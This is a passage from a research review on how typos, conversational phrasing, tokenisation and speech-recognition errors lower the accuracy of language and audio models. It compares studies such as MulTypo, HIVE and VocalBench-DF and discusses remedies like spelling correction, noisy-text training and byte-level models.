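The damage depended on how the errors were distributed as well as on their number. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one edit in each of 50%, although the totals were similar. Readers can usually recognise a word with one wrong letter from the words around it, but may be unable to recover one with three. The kind of edit mattered even more. When errors altered 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered the score by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered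 it by 2.4.

MulTypo's headline results cast doubt on whether accuracy really stays flat up to 12%. At a typo rate of 10%, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their clean scores, depending on family and size. The studies of typists imply errors in at most about one word in ten, so these models may lose accuracy even with ordinary typing.

Most of this conflict disappears when the comparison covers only English, the one language HIVE tested. MulTypo's averages combine several languages, and the other languages lost far more:

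| Model family | English, clean | English, 10% typos | Relative loss in English | Average relative loss in seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 56.4 | 57.5 | None (gained 2.0%) | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 | 62.3 | 58.8 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 3.0% | 7.9% |

The English losses average about 2%, compared with about 7% in the other languages. Typos are unlikely to have caused Gemma's gain, so changes of about a point can probably arise from chance or from the details of the test.

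Qwen's loss of 3.5 points in English is harder to dismiss, and the language of the test can't explain it. HIVE's limited precision may partly explain why its results differ. On GSM8K, the effect of neighbouring-key errors varied by about 3 points between combinations of model and run. An average over six combinations, as in the test with varying amounts of noise, would be uncertain by more than a point. A real loss of one or two points at a typo rate of 10% could therefore look like no loss.

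The two experiments differed in several other ways that could make MulTypo's losses larger:

- MulTypo's averages include models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, whereas HIVE's smallest model had 7 billion.
- MulTypo placed typos throughout the test material, including in worked examples that came before the question. HIVE altered only the question.
- MulTypo often deleted letters, which none of HIVE's operators did.
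- HIVE always took the most probable next token. MulTypo used the default settings of its software, which normally choose tokens partly at random.

The noise floors can't help us choose between the results, because MulTypo reports no rerun to compare with HIVE's 7.5%. Chance is unlikely to have produced a consistent loss across languages and tasks, but it could easily explain a one-point difference between two English scores. Separating the remaining explanations would require running the same models on the same English questions with both generators, which neither team did.

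For English text and models of about this size, one typo in every ten words seems to lower scores by zero to a few points. Losses in one experiment became large enough to see at 12%, but the evidence doesn't support a sharp threshold there.

### Whether larger models cope better

The MulTypo team says that model size doesn't guarantee robustness and that larger models are more robust, two statements that are hard to reconcile. Their results at a typo rate of 10% can support either one, depending on how the loss is measured. The percentages below are the team's, and the points lost are calculated from them.

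| Model family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion) | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

In the Gemma and OLMo families, the share of the score lost falls by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, but the number of points lost barely changes. The largest Gemma model scored about 61 on clean text and the smallest about 24, so a similar loss in points is a much smaller share of the large model's score. Qwen doesn't follow the pattern on either measure. Its medium model lost the most, and its large model lost the same share as its small one.

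The number of points lost shows how many extra wrong answers typos cause, and by that measure the larger models did no better. Relative loss is closer to a measure of how often a typo spoils an answer the model would otherwise have got right. By that measure, larger models did better in two of the three model families. Their advantage may be greater than the percentages suggest, because more of a small model's score comes from lucky guesses, which typos don't reduce.

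Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between size and robustness. The largest model they tested, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), lost 9.8% on a set of long reasoning puzzles, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gained slightly. This comparison is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, since a model as small as Llama 3.2 1B may do little better than guess on such puzzles. Kodavali and Singh suspect that Phi-4 and Phi-3.5-mini are fragile because their training relied heavily on synthetic text, which contains few mistakes, but didn't test this explanation.

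These comparisons only cover models with up to 14 billion parameters. Larger models seem to handle typing errors somewhat better, but the differences between model families are just as large, so the trend is not a reliable guide to much bigger models.

### Instruction tuning and worked examples

Instruction tuning raised scores on clean prompts in MulTypo's tests but didn't reduce the damage from typos. At typo rates of 10% and 40%, the tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. The tuned Gemma models, for example, fell from about 48 to 33 on arithmetic at the 40% rate. MulTypo suggests that tuning makes models more brittle because developers mostly use clean prompts for it. A simpler explanation is that the tuned models started higher and so had more correct answers to lose. They usually still outscored the base models even at 40% typos, so these results don't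 justify choosing a base model for messy input.

Kodavali and Singh report that tuned models withstood changes better than base models in an instruction-following test. The changes altered what the instructions asked for, such as four responses instead of two, so the result isn't evidence about how models handle typing errors.

Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't close the gap between clean and mistyped questions either. MulTypo tested models with zero, one, three or five examples. With up to three, Gemma and Qwen improved on both kinds of question, but the gap stayed nearly the same. OLMo didn't improve and sometimes got worse. However, the examples had typos at the same rate as the test question, and only their answers were clean. The experiment therefore shows that mistyped examples don't teach a model to read mistyped questions. It leaves open whether clean examples would help,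 or examples that pair a misspelt question with its correction.

### Commercial and frontier models

The closest thing to a recent test of commercial models is a small experiment in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). Lou and Shin were interested in people who represent themselves in court and describe their problems without a lawyer's editing. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams, put a typo into every fourth, third or second word, and gave the questions to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, three of OpenAI's smaller models.

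Typos generally lowered accuracy, though adding more did not always lower it further, and the ranking of the three models changed. GPT-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo...", even though the prompt asked only for the letter of the answer. With 100 questions, each score is uncertain by about 5 points, so the changes in ranking may well be due to chance. Lou and Shin describe the experiment as a demonstration and draw no firm conclusions.

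Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how ordinary typos affect the answers of the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. The results for small models don't fill that gap. Hu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as estimates for deployed frontier assistants, partly because Qwen3 8B recovered most of its losses from typing errors when it reasoned before answering. It is reasonable to predict smaller losses for the strongest current models.

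### Search systems and agents

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find before it answers. A typo can cause errors in both the search and the model's reading of the question. Even if the model can read a misspelt name, the search component may fail to match it and return the wrong documents, so the model bases its answer on passages that don't fit the question.

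*QE-RAG* (2025) added three kinds of error to search queries in six datasets: pressing a neighbouring key, confusing characters that look alike, and misspelling words. Answers got worse, and existing methods for improving retrieval gave little protection. Correcting the query before the search helped, and so did training the search component on queries with errors. *RARE* (2025) also puts typos into queries. It alters documents only by removing the answer or by translating the text into another language and back, so it doesn't test documents that contain typos.

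Company wikis, support tickets and forum posts are rarely edited carefully, so they often contain typos. MulTypo's reading comprehension task gives a rough indication of the effect, because its passages contained typos too. Gemma 3 4B's score on that task fell by almost 12 points as the typo rate rose from 10% to 40%. However, the model was given the right passage, so the result doesn't account for failures to find it.

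Agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, could be even more sensitive. A chatbot only has to understand that "Novmeber" means "November", but an agent also has to write the correct date into a calendar request. If it copies a mistyped file name or address exactly, the tool may fail or act on the wrong item. Hu and colleagues' paper has "LLM Agents" in its title, but they tested only single questions, with no tools and no later turns in which a user could correct a mistake. Chen and colleagues tested tool-calling tasks, but with changes milder than typos. Even those changes affected which tasks a model passed, though they barely moved its average score, so a test of typos on agents should also count the tasks that flip between passing and failing.

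### Image generators

Misspelled prompts for image generators need a different kind of test, because a prompt has no single correct picture and usually produces a new one on every run. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) searched for typos, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings that would make the generators of that time draw something other than what the prompt described. They found such errors without access to the models' internal workings. A person could have made any of these mistakes, but they count as adversarial perturbations because the researchers selected them for causing failures. The results show that a plausible typo could spoil an image in 2023. To measure how often accidental typos spoil images in a current generator, researchers would have to use typos not selected for their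 effect and compare the resulting images with the variation between repeated runs of the clean prompt.

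## Why an error disrupts the model, and what restores its reading

A typo that a person barely notices can spoil a model's answer, and replacing one letter does more harm than swapping two letters. Both effects are related to tokens, but the number of tokens an error breaks explains only part of the damage.

### One misspelt word, token by token

Given the definition "a young swan", a language model should produce the word "cygnet". Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, used thousands of such definitions to study how models read typos. In one example, a stray "e" turns "young" into "youneg".

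Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a list of tokens by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text. "Young" is common enough to become a single token. The tokeniser then applies the same joins to each new request. In "youneg", the extra "e" separates the "n" from the "g", so the tokeniser can't assemble "young" and returns two other pieces.

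| Version | Tokens | Difference from the clean version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | a / young / swan | None |
| Mistyped | a / you / neg / swan | One extra letter, and one token has become two |
| Split differently | a / y / oung / swan | Same letters, but one token has become two |

The pieces "you" and "neg" occur in normal text, but neither has anything to do with youth. The model has to infer from "swan" and the rest of the prompt that they belong together and stand for "young". Not every typo breaks up a word. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, point out that a tokeniser built from web text may include a common typo such as "teh" as a token of its own.

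Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this effect with five families of tokeniser. When they replaced 10% of characters at random, each replaced character altered between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. But for the same number of altered tokens, deleting words shifted the model's representation of a sentence about three times as far as replacing characters did. A misspelt word usually leaves some evidence of what the writer meant, which is lost when the word is deleted.

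### What token survival predicts

Hu and colleagues tokenised each clean question and its altered version with the tokenisers of the models they tested, then measured the share of original tokens that survived and the share of the altered version's tokens that were new. Across 18 of HIVE's operators, survival correlated strongly with the change in accuracy (r = +0.79), so operators that left more of the original tokens intact generally lowered accuracy less. The share of new tokens correlated only weakly with the change in accuracy (r = -0.28).

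Compressing a spoken question left only 52.1% of the original tokens and lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, while replacing words with ones that sound alike left 99.0% and had almost no effect on accuracy. This link between tokens kept and accuracy doesn't depend on the compressed questions, since the correlation rose to +0.82 without them.

Two operators lowered the score despite keeping most of the tokens. Adding fillers such as "um" to a written question kept 94.7% of its tokens but lowered the score by 2.6 points, perhaps because the fillers made the text 46% longer and diluted the facts. Moving the question in front of the facts kept 95.7% and lowered the score by 1.8 points, so the order of the tokens matters too.

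A correlation over 18 operators can't show that losing tokens causes the errors. Several of the operators are variants of the same spoken rewrite, so they are not 18 independent tests. Compression also removes words, reorders facts and sometimes changes the question, any of which could lower accuracy even if tokenisation had no effect.

Hu and colleagues found that replacing a letter in a word did much more harm than swapping two letters, as in "sehets" for "sheets", even though both errors should break the word's token. This suggests that broken tokens aren't the whole explanation. Swapping or doubling letters keeps all the original ones, while replacement loses one. To find out how much the letters matter, researchers need to change the tokens without changing the text.

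### Same text, different tokens

The third row of the table above shows this method, called retokenisation, in which researchers feed the model a correct word in pieces that its tokeniser would not normally choose. The most extreme version makes every character a separate token.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems that HIVE also used, in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*. Qwen3-30B, an open model, scored 94.1% with normal tokens, 93.5% when each word was split at a random point, and 91.4% with one token per character. The larger Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.6% to 88.3% with one token per character. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports similarly small losses in Chinese, where Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.6 points on exam questions and 2.0 on arithmetic.

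Splitting text into unfamiliar tokens can by itself make small models much less accurate. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single characters. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B lost between 2 and 9 points, but the smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost between 31 and 36.

Developers normally train models on only one split of each text, so the tolerance of the better models needs explaining. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* compared OLMo-2 7B's internal state after a normal prompt with its state after the same prompt split differently, at successive stages of training. The difference shrank during training but never disappeared, and the average shift in the final layer grew. The average shift followed the same pattern for mistyped prompts.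 Models therefore seem to learn a good deal about spelling from ordinary training, which may help explain why newer translation models coped better with typos without special training.

Zhuo and colleagues also changed the text itself, in three ways:

- **Typos.** They made four edits to each chosen word: deleting a letter, replacing one, swapping two and inserting one.
- **Shuffling.** They put all the letters of a word in random order, so "fiber" could become "frebi".
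- **Invisible characters.** They inserted characters that don't show on the screen after every visible one.

The table gives GSM8K scores for Qwen3-30B answering directly and for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons first.

| Change to the problem | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| 30% of words shuffled | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| All words shuffled | 40.7% | 90.4% |
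| 30% of words with four typos each | 48.2% | 74.8% |
| All words with four typos each | 1.1% | 16.0% |
| One invisible character after each visible one | 43.4% | 88.5% |
| Three invisible characters after each visible one | 2.6% | 70.6% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only 4 points when the letters in every word were shuffled, even though shuffling breaks up nearly every token and makes the text almost unreadable to people. It lost almost 20 when fewer than a third of the words had four typos. Shuffled words keep all their letters, while the typos delete some and replace others. When Zhuo and colleagues tested the four edits separately, deletion did the most damage and insertion the least, which also suggests that missing letters matter more than broken tokens.

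These scores don't measure how well a model handles everyday typing, where four errors in one word are rare. GSM8K has also been public since 2021, so a model may recognise a garbled problem from its numbers and a few intact words.

Another of Zhuo and colleagues' experiments shows that the tokens still matter. They inserted a visible "A" after every character, and Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%. Inserting two each time did less harm, because the tokeniser had been merging the single "A"s with neighbouring letters, which hid the letters inside unrelated tokens. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, two "A"s no longer did less harm than one, although the text was the same.

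The invisible characters also limit HIVE's finding that added tokens do little harm. In large numbers they defeated most of the models, even though they leave every letter in place and in order. These experiments suggest that a typo does serious damage when the remaining letters and the context no longer identify the word. Broken tokens make the word harder to recover, especially for small models.

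### How a model puts the word back together

Yang and colleagues looked for where a model recovers a word from its separate letters. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. At each layer, they compared these vectors with those the model uses for whole tokens. They counted a word as recovered if its normal token was among the five closest matches at any position in the text. At the best layer, Gemma 2 9B had recovered about 96% of the original tokens, Llama 3.2 3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen2.5 7B just over half.

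They then removed the part of the letters' vectors that pointed towards the recovered word. Doing this from the early layers onward lowered accuracy substantially, but starting in later layers had little effect. Blocking letters of the same word from exchanging information in the early layers also reduced recovery and accuracy. These interventions are much better evidence of a cause than a correlation is.

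However, the amount of recovery doesn't explain the differences between models, since Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost far more points. Timing may be the reason, because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and the rest too late to be of much use. All the letters in these tests were correct, so the tests show how a model reassembles a broken word but not how it deals with a wrong letter.

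Tsuji and colleagues studied wrong letters directly. They examined ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using only definitions that each model answered correctly when clean. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word. For every neuron, a single unit inside a layer, they recorded the average activation on three sets of text and calculated a score:

score = activation on mistyped text − the higher of its activations on clean text and on correctly spelled text split differently

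Subtracting the second value excludes neurons that respond only to an unusual split. The researchers called the top 0.5% "typo neurons" and disabled them by setting their output to zero. The table shows accuracy before and after this change for six of the models.

| Model | Clean text | Text with one typo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% → 84% | 86% → 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 96% | 95% → 91% |
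| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% → 73% | 69% → 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 83% | 94% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100% → 84% | 92% → 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% → 93% | 96% → 85% |

Disabling the typo neurons did much more harm than disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so they clearly do something important. But in seven of the ten models, disabling them lowered scores on clean text by at least as many points as on mistyped text, so they aren't dedicated to repairing typos. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also handle grammar and word structure in general. Their method can't distinguish a neuron that helps to repair a typo from one that the typo has disrupted.

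A single typo harmed the larger models less, and in the Gemma family disabling the neurons had less effect as model size increased. With 16 typos instead of one, most of the models had many more strongly responding neurons, but Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 32B didn't. The location of the neurons depended more on model family than on size. With one typo, Gemma had many in its early layers, while Llama and Qwen had many in their late ones. All the models had some in the middle layers, where a model draws on the wider context.

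The same study looked for attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, that behaved differently when a typo was present. These heads spread their attention widely instead of concentrating on a few tokens, which would be consistent with using context to guess the word. In Gemma 2 2B, disabling three of them lowered accuracy on mistyped text to 75%, compared with 80% for three random heads. But in Gemma 2 27B, accuracy was higher with these heads disabled (67%) than with random heads disabled (33%). Since the researchers ran each experiment only once and a single head can have a large effect, this is weak evidence that any heads specialise in typos.

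### Reasoning before answering

If a model can still recover a misspelt word, letting it reason before answering should help. Hu and colleagues tested this on 164 GSM8K problems with Qwen3 8B, which can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. They measured each drop in score against the score on error-free problems in the same mode. Reasoning raised that error-free score from 78.7% to 88.4%.

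| Change to the question | Points lost without reasoning | Points lost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Letter replaced at random | 7.3 | No measurable loss |
| Letter replaced by a neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Rewritten as conversation | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Rewritten as a prepared talk | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Reasoning repaired letter replacements most fully, even though replacing a letter destroys the word's original token. This contradicts Hu and colleagues' argument that reasoning repairs the changes that leave the original tokens in place. A better explanation is that the typos left enough evidence to identify the word, while compression had removed or rearranged facts that reasoning could not recover. With only 164 problems, one extra mistake lowers the score by 0.6 points, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

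Heavier noise limits how much reasoning helps. Zhuo and colleagues found that when 30% of the words had four typos each, reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's score from 48.2% to 61.6%, still far below its score on clean text. When every word had four typos, the model scored under 3% with or without reasoning. Reasoning can also lower scores. With every word shuffled, Qwen3-235B scored 71.6% when it answered directly but 58.0% when it reasoned first.

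### Correcting the spelling first

A spelling corrector placed in front of the model would turn "youneg" back into "young" and so restore the original token. Tao and colleagues say this kind of clean-up is still the dominant approach in deployed systems. They expect it to help search most, because changed letters seriously disrupt search components. Chat models are less sensitive, so they should gain less. Tao and colleagues predict this from how the models respond to noise; they didn't test a corrector. *QE-RAG* found that correcting queries improved retrieval, which is consistent with their prediction.

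No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a current chat model's answers with and without a separate spelling corrector. The nearest test comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who told Qwen3-30B to rewrite each problem cleanly before solving it:

| Change to the problem | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four typos in 30% of words | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
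| Four typos in 50% of words | 29.5% | 25.3% | 28.1% |
| 30% of words shuffled | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |

Telling the model to rewrite the problem made almost no difference with the milder typos and seems to have done harm at 50%. One reason is that the model already rewrote nearly every such problem without being told to. It also can't write down a word it has failed to recognise. When one invisible character followed each visible one, the model rewrote less often unprompted. In that case the instruction raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and adding a worked example raised it to 78.8%.

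A separate corrector could do better only if it recovered words that the main model couldn't. An ordinary spell checker is unlikely to do this often, since it uses far less context than a language model. It could also "correct" an unusual surname or a variable name and add a mistake to a request that the model would have read properly. Dictation tools that rewrite the user's words carry a similar risk.

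### Training on noisy text

Developers could instead train a model on text with errors. Hu and colleagues tried a light version of this with Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model answer clean questions, kept the correct answers, and trained it to give those same answers to the altered questions. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of additional weights. The "rank" of these weights sets how much they can change the model's behaviour. These are the scores on questions altered with random seeds that the training had not used:

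| Version of the model | Clean | Conversational | Prepared talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| High-rank training | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Low-rank training | 60.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |

High-rank training closed the gap between clean and conversational questions mainly by making the model worse at clean ones. Low-rank training preserved most of the clean score but didn't improve the conversational one. Hu and colleagues conclude that light adaptation can't remove the harm from input errors. They tested one model and three settings, and the reported scores are for spoken-style rewrites, so the results provide little evidence about typos.

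Tao and colleagues got a better result with changed letters. They also used LoRA, training a number of weights equal to about 0.5% of those in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative improved by 5% when a tenth of the characters were wrong and by 19% when three tenths were, with no loss on clean text. Fully retraining the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved its sorting of news stories by 13% when three tenths of the characters were wrong, and its score on clean text rose from 67% to 68%.

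So light training doesn't always trade accuracy on clean input for accuracy on noisy input. The two experiments used different noise and different tasks, so it's hard to say why one worked. Choosing between a few labels is easier than solving an arithmetic problem, and a model may learn common misspellings more easily than a rambling style of speech. Tao and colleagues' largest gains also came at noise levels far above the 1% to 2% of wrong characters that the typing studies found.

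The choice of training errors also matters. In another experiment, with models that represent sentences for search, Tao and colleagues found that training on changed letters helped only with changed letters, while training on a mixture of errors also preserved robustness to missing words. Developers would therefore need training errors that resemble those their users make, and the earlier translation research found that synthetic errors only partly substitute for human ones.

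### Changing the tokeniser, or reading bytes

A smaller repair is to remove rarely used tokens from the model's vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding creates some tokens only as steps towards longer words. They rarely appear in training, but a misspelling can produce them. *LiteToken* (2026) removes these tokens, which reduced the loss on question answering from 1.78% to 0.82% for Qwen3-8B and from 0.98% to 0.29% for Qwen3-32B. The test used misspellings chosen to trigger those tokens, so the benefit for ordinary typos is probably smaller.

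*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) keeps the usual tokens but adds information about their spelling. Along with each token's vector, the model receives a summary of up to 16 of the token's bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The model would then have direct information about the letters in "you" and "neg" instead of having to infer them.

Models that read bytes or characters don't use word pieces, so the extra letter in "youneg" adds one unit and leaves the others unchanged. Tao and colleagues gave CANINE, which reads characters, the same training as three models that read word pieces, then replaced a tenth of the characters in a test of sentence similarity. CANINE kept 70% of its score on the unaltered text, while the others kept between 49% and 55%. Reading characters helped considerably, but CANINE's 30% loss can't come from broken word pieces. These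 models produce representations of sentences, so the result may not carry over to models that write answers.

Altıntaş and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of language models that generate text. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture and dataset, changing only the tokeniser. They then tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions that native speakers had altered in realistic ways. The table shows how much accuracy was lost in English, as a share of accuracy on the unaltered questions.

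| Tokeniser | Spelling and grammar errors | Typos, scanning errors and spacing |
|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% |
| Comma (word pieces) | 5% | 11% |
| TokenMonster (word pieces) | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% |

The byte-level model did best on spelling and grammar but was barely better than average on the category that includes typos. Three models that use word pieces beat it in that category, including the two in the table. TokenMonster, which limits the number of ways it can split the same word, was also the most robust across all the changes and languages. Splitting words more consistently may therefore help as much as abandoning word pieces. The benchmark began with only 40 general questions, so differences of a few points between tokenisers are uncertain.

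A byte-level model needs more computation than one with a tokeniser to read the same amount of text, both in training and in use. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokeniser design affects robustness more than model size does. They trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokeniser, and these lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their clean accuracy. But they name noise, the category that contains typos, as the exception. For typos, a larger model with an ordinary tokeniser could help as much as a model that reads bytes.

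## How speech, transcripts and dictation tools change answers

Someone asks a voice assistant to book a flight to New York, then changes the destination to Boston before finishing the sentence. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this request to show what a voice assistant must handle. Four things can alter such a request before a language model answers it: the speaker's phrasing, the room and accent, the recogniser's mistakes, and a dictation tool that rewrites the transcript. In the table, the speaker's words come from that paper, and the later rows are invented.

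| Source of change | The request at this point | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Book me a flight um... to New York, actually, wait... make that Boston | A filler and an abandoned destination |
| Room and accent | The same words, with a television on and a long pause after "New York" | Some sounds are hard to make out, and the request seems to end at the pause |
| Recogniser | book me a flight to new york actually wait make that austin | One city becomes another |
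| Dictation tool | Book a flight to New York and Austin. | The correction disappears |

A person who heard the original sentence would book Boston. The text in the last row is fluent and shows no sign of an error. A model that takes audio directly skips the last two steps but can still mishear a word.

### Conversational phrasing

Hu and colleagues measured the effects of phrasing and rewriting with HIVE's voice operators, using the same five open models and six benchmarks as their typing tests. The table shows the accuracy lost as a share of accuracy on clean questions. The last column includes only questions whose meaning a model judged unchanged.

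| Version of the question | Loss on all questions | Loss on questions judged unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Conversational, with fillers deleted | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Prepared talk | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Written, with fillers added | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Written, without capitals or punctuation | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Conversational, then tightened in the same order | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Conversational, then compressed | 24.1% | 14.9% |

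Conversational phrasing did more harm than neighbouring-key typos, which lowered accuracy by 5.0%. Deleting the fillers from the conversational version changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. Yet fillers did lower accuracy when Hu and colleagues added them to a written question. They conclude that conversational speech has several features that can each lower accuracy, so the others still have an effect when one is removed.

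Loose sentence structure seems to be the most important of these. In one arithmetic problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and two DVDs have already been played 356 and 135 times. Llama 3.1 8B correctly subtracted each number from 1,000 and added the results to get 1,509. In the conversational version, where the 1,000-play limit appeared in a long chain of clauses, the model applied the limit to both DVDs together and answered 509.

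Hu and colleagues read 20 problems that this model solved only in the written version. In 11, the model attached a fact to the wrong thing or left it out, and in five it lost track of the final question. It made no arithmetic errors in any of the 20. The sample is small and comes from one model, but the result fits the finding that deleting all capitals and punctuation from a written question reduced performance by only 2.7%. A missing full stop does little harm if each sentence is still clear, but long chains of clauses joined by "and" can obscure which fact belongs to which object.

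Scores fell most when the model had to write out a solution. Conversational phrasing lowered scores by 5.7 points on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K and 6.2 on programming, compared with 1.6 on multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B's programming score fell 20.3 points. The gap was smaller for multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, where scores fell 4.1 points.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that speaking lowers scores on arithmetic and code by 6 to 7 points more than typing does, but makes no difference on multiple choice. Their average for speech includes the compressed questions, and leaving those out shrinks the gap on GSM8K from 6.6 points to 3.2. The gap also depends on how many typos the researchers inserted, so the result doesn't show that a person would get better answers by typing.

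The speech results, like HIVE's typing results, cover only single questions in English and open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The simulated speech also contained too many fillers, so the loss for ordinary speakers may be smaller than 7%. Stronger models may do better, although reasoning before answering hardly helped Qwen3 8B with conversational questions.

### Models that hear the audio

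Many voice assistants now use models that take audio directly. In *VOCALBENCH-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested 22 such models on 2,300 general-knowledge questions read by a synthetic voice. They disturbed the recordings in nine ways and divided each model's score by its score on the undisturbed recordings, so 1.00 means no loss. For comparison, they ran a chained system in which the Whisper recogniser passed its transcript to GPT-4o.

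| Disturbance | What the recording contains | Average of 22 audio models | Whisper and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Unrelated talk, then a fresh start and the question | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Correction | A different question, then the intended one | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Repetition | Repeated words or parts of words | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| White noise | A steady hiss | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Other voices | Quieter speech in the background | 0.88 | 0.94 |
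| Fillers | "Um", "you know" | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Pauses | Silences between words | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Return | The question, unrelated talk, then a request to answer the question | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Music | Background music | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Restarts, corrections and repetitions lowered scores the most, while background music barely lowered them. The average for restarts doesn't describe a typical model, because fourteen of the models scored below 0.30 and the other eight scored at least 0.87. Liu and colleagues suggest that the failing models relied on what was said first and never updated.

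A limit on audio length could explain many of these failures more simply. VocalNet-qwen25-7B scored 0.99 when the restart condition lasted about 28 seconds but only 0.22 when it lasted 45. Whisper's encoder takes audio in 30-second segments, and 11 of the 14 failing models use that encoder. If their software dropped everything after the first segment, the models never received the question. That would also explain why VocalNet-qwen25-7B scored 0.97 when the question came before the unrelated talk. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and some models with a Whisper encoder passed.

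Repeated sounds were a more widespread problem. Repeating whole words left the average at 0.95, but repeating the first sound of words lowered it to 0.72, and repeating sounds anywhere in a word to 0.65. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B correctly answered Nigeria when asked fluently which African country has the largest population, but answered South Africa when asked which "A-african cou-country" does. Repeating part of a word changes its sound much as a typo changes its spelling, while repeating a whole word leaves an intact copy.

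White noise and other voices had the same average effect, but Liu and colleagues added the white noise at a lower volume. With the white noise at its loudest, the open models they tested kept between 40% and 76% of their accuracy. One background sound cut the score of GPT-4o-audio, the only commercial model, to 0.20. It is unclear which sound did this, because the paper attributes the drop to white noise in its main results but to music in its detailed results.

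The chained system averaged 0.95 over all nine disturbances, compared with 0.82 for the audio models. Most of those audio models are much weaker than GPT-4o, so these averages are a poor comparison of the two designs. GPT-4o-audio is a fairer match for the chained system. Excluding white noise, where the main results place the disputed score, GPT-4o-audio averaged about 0.97 and the chained system 0.96. Kimi-Audio, an open model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, averaged 0.98 over all nine. A good audio model can therefore handle these disturbances about as well as a chained system.

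A system that transcribes speech and passes the text to a language model also depends heavily on its speech recogniser. When Liu and colleagues replaced Whisper with the older Wav2Vec, GPT-4o kept only 9% of its accuracy in the loudest white noise, down from 70% with Whisper.

Liu and colleagues report a score of 0.97 for people, but the raters only judged whether they could understand what the voice meant. They didn't answer the questions, so the score measures how intelligible the recordings were rather than how well people do on the test. The synthetic speech also gives no separate measure of accent, and it lacks a real speaker's hesitations and the distortion of a poor telephone line.

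### Misheard words and invented sentences

A speech recogniser often replaces a word with one that sounds similar. Such replacements did almost no harm in HIVE, but the program made at most three per question and never changed a number. Ordinary prose also usually gives enough context to recover the right word.

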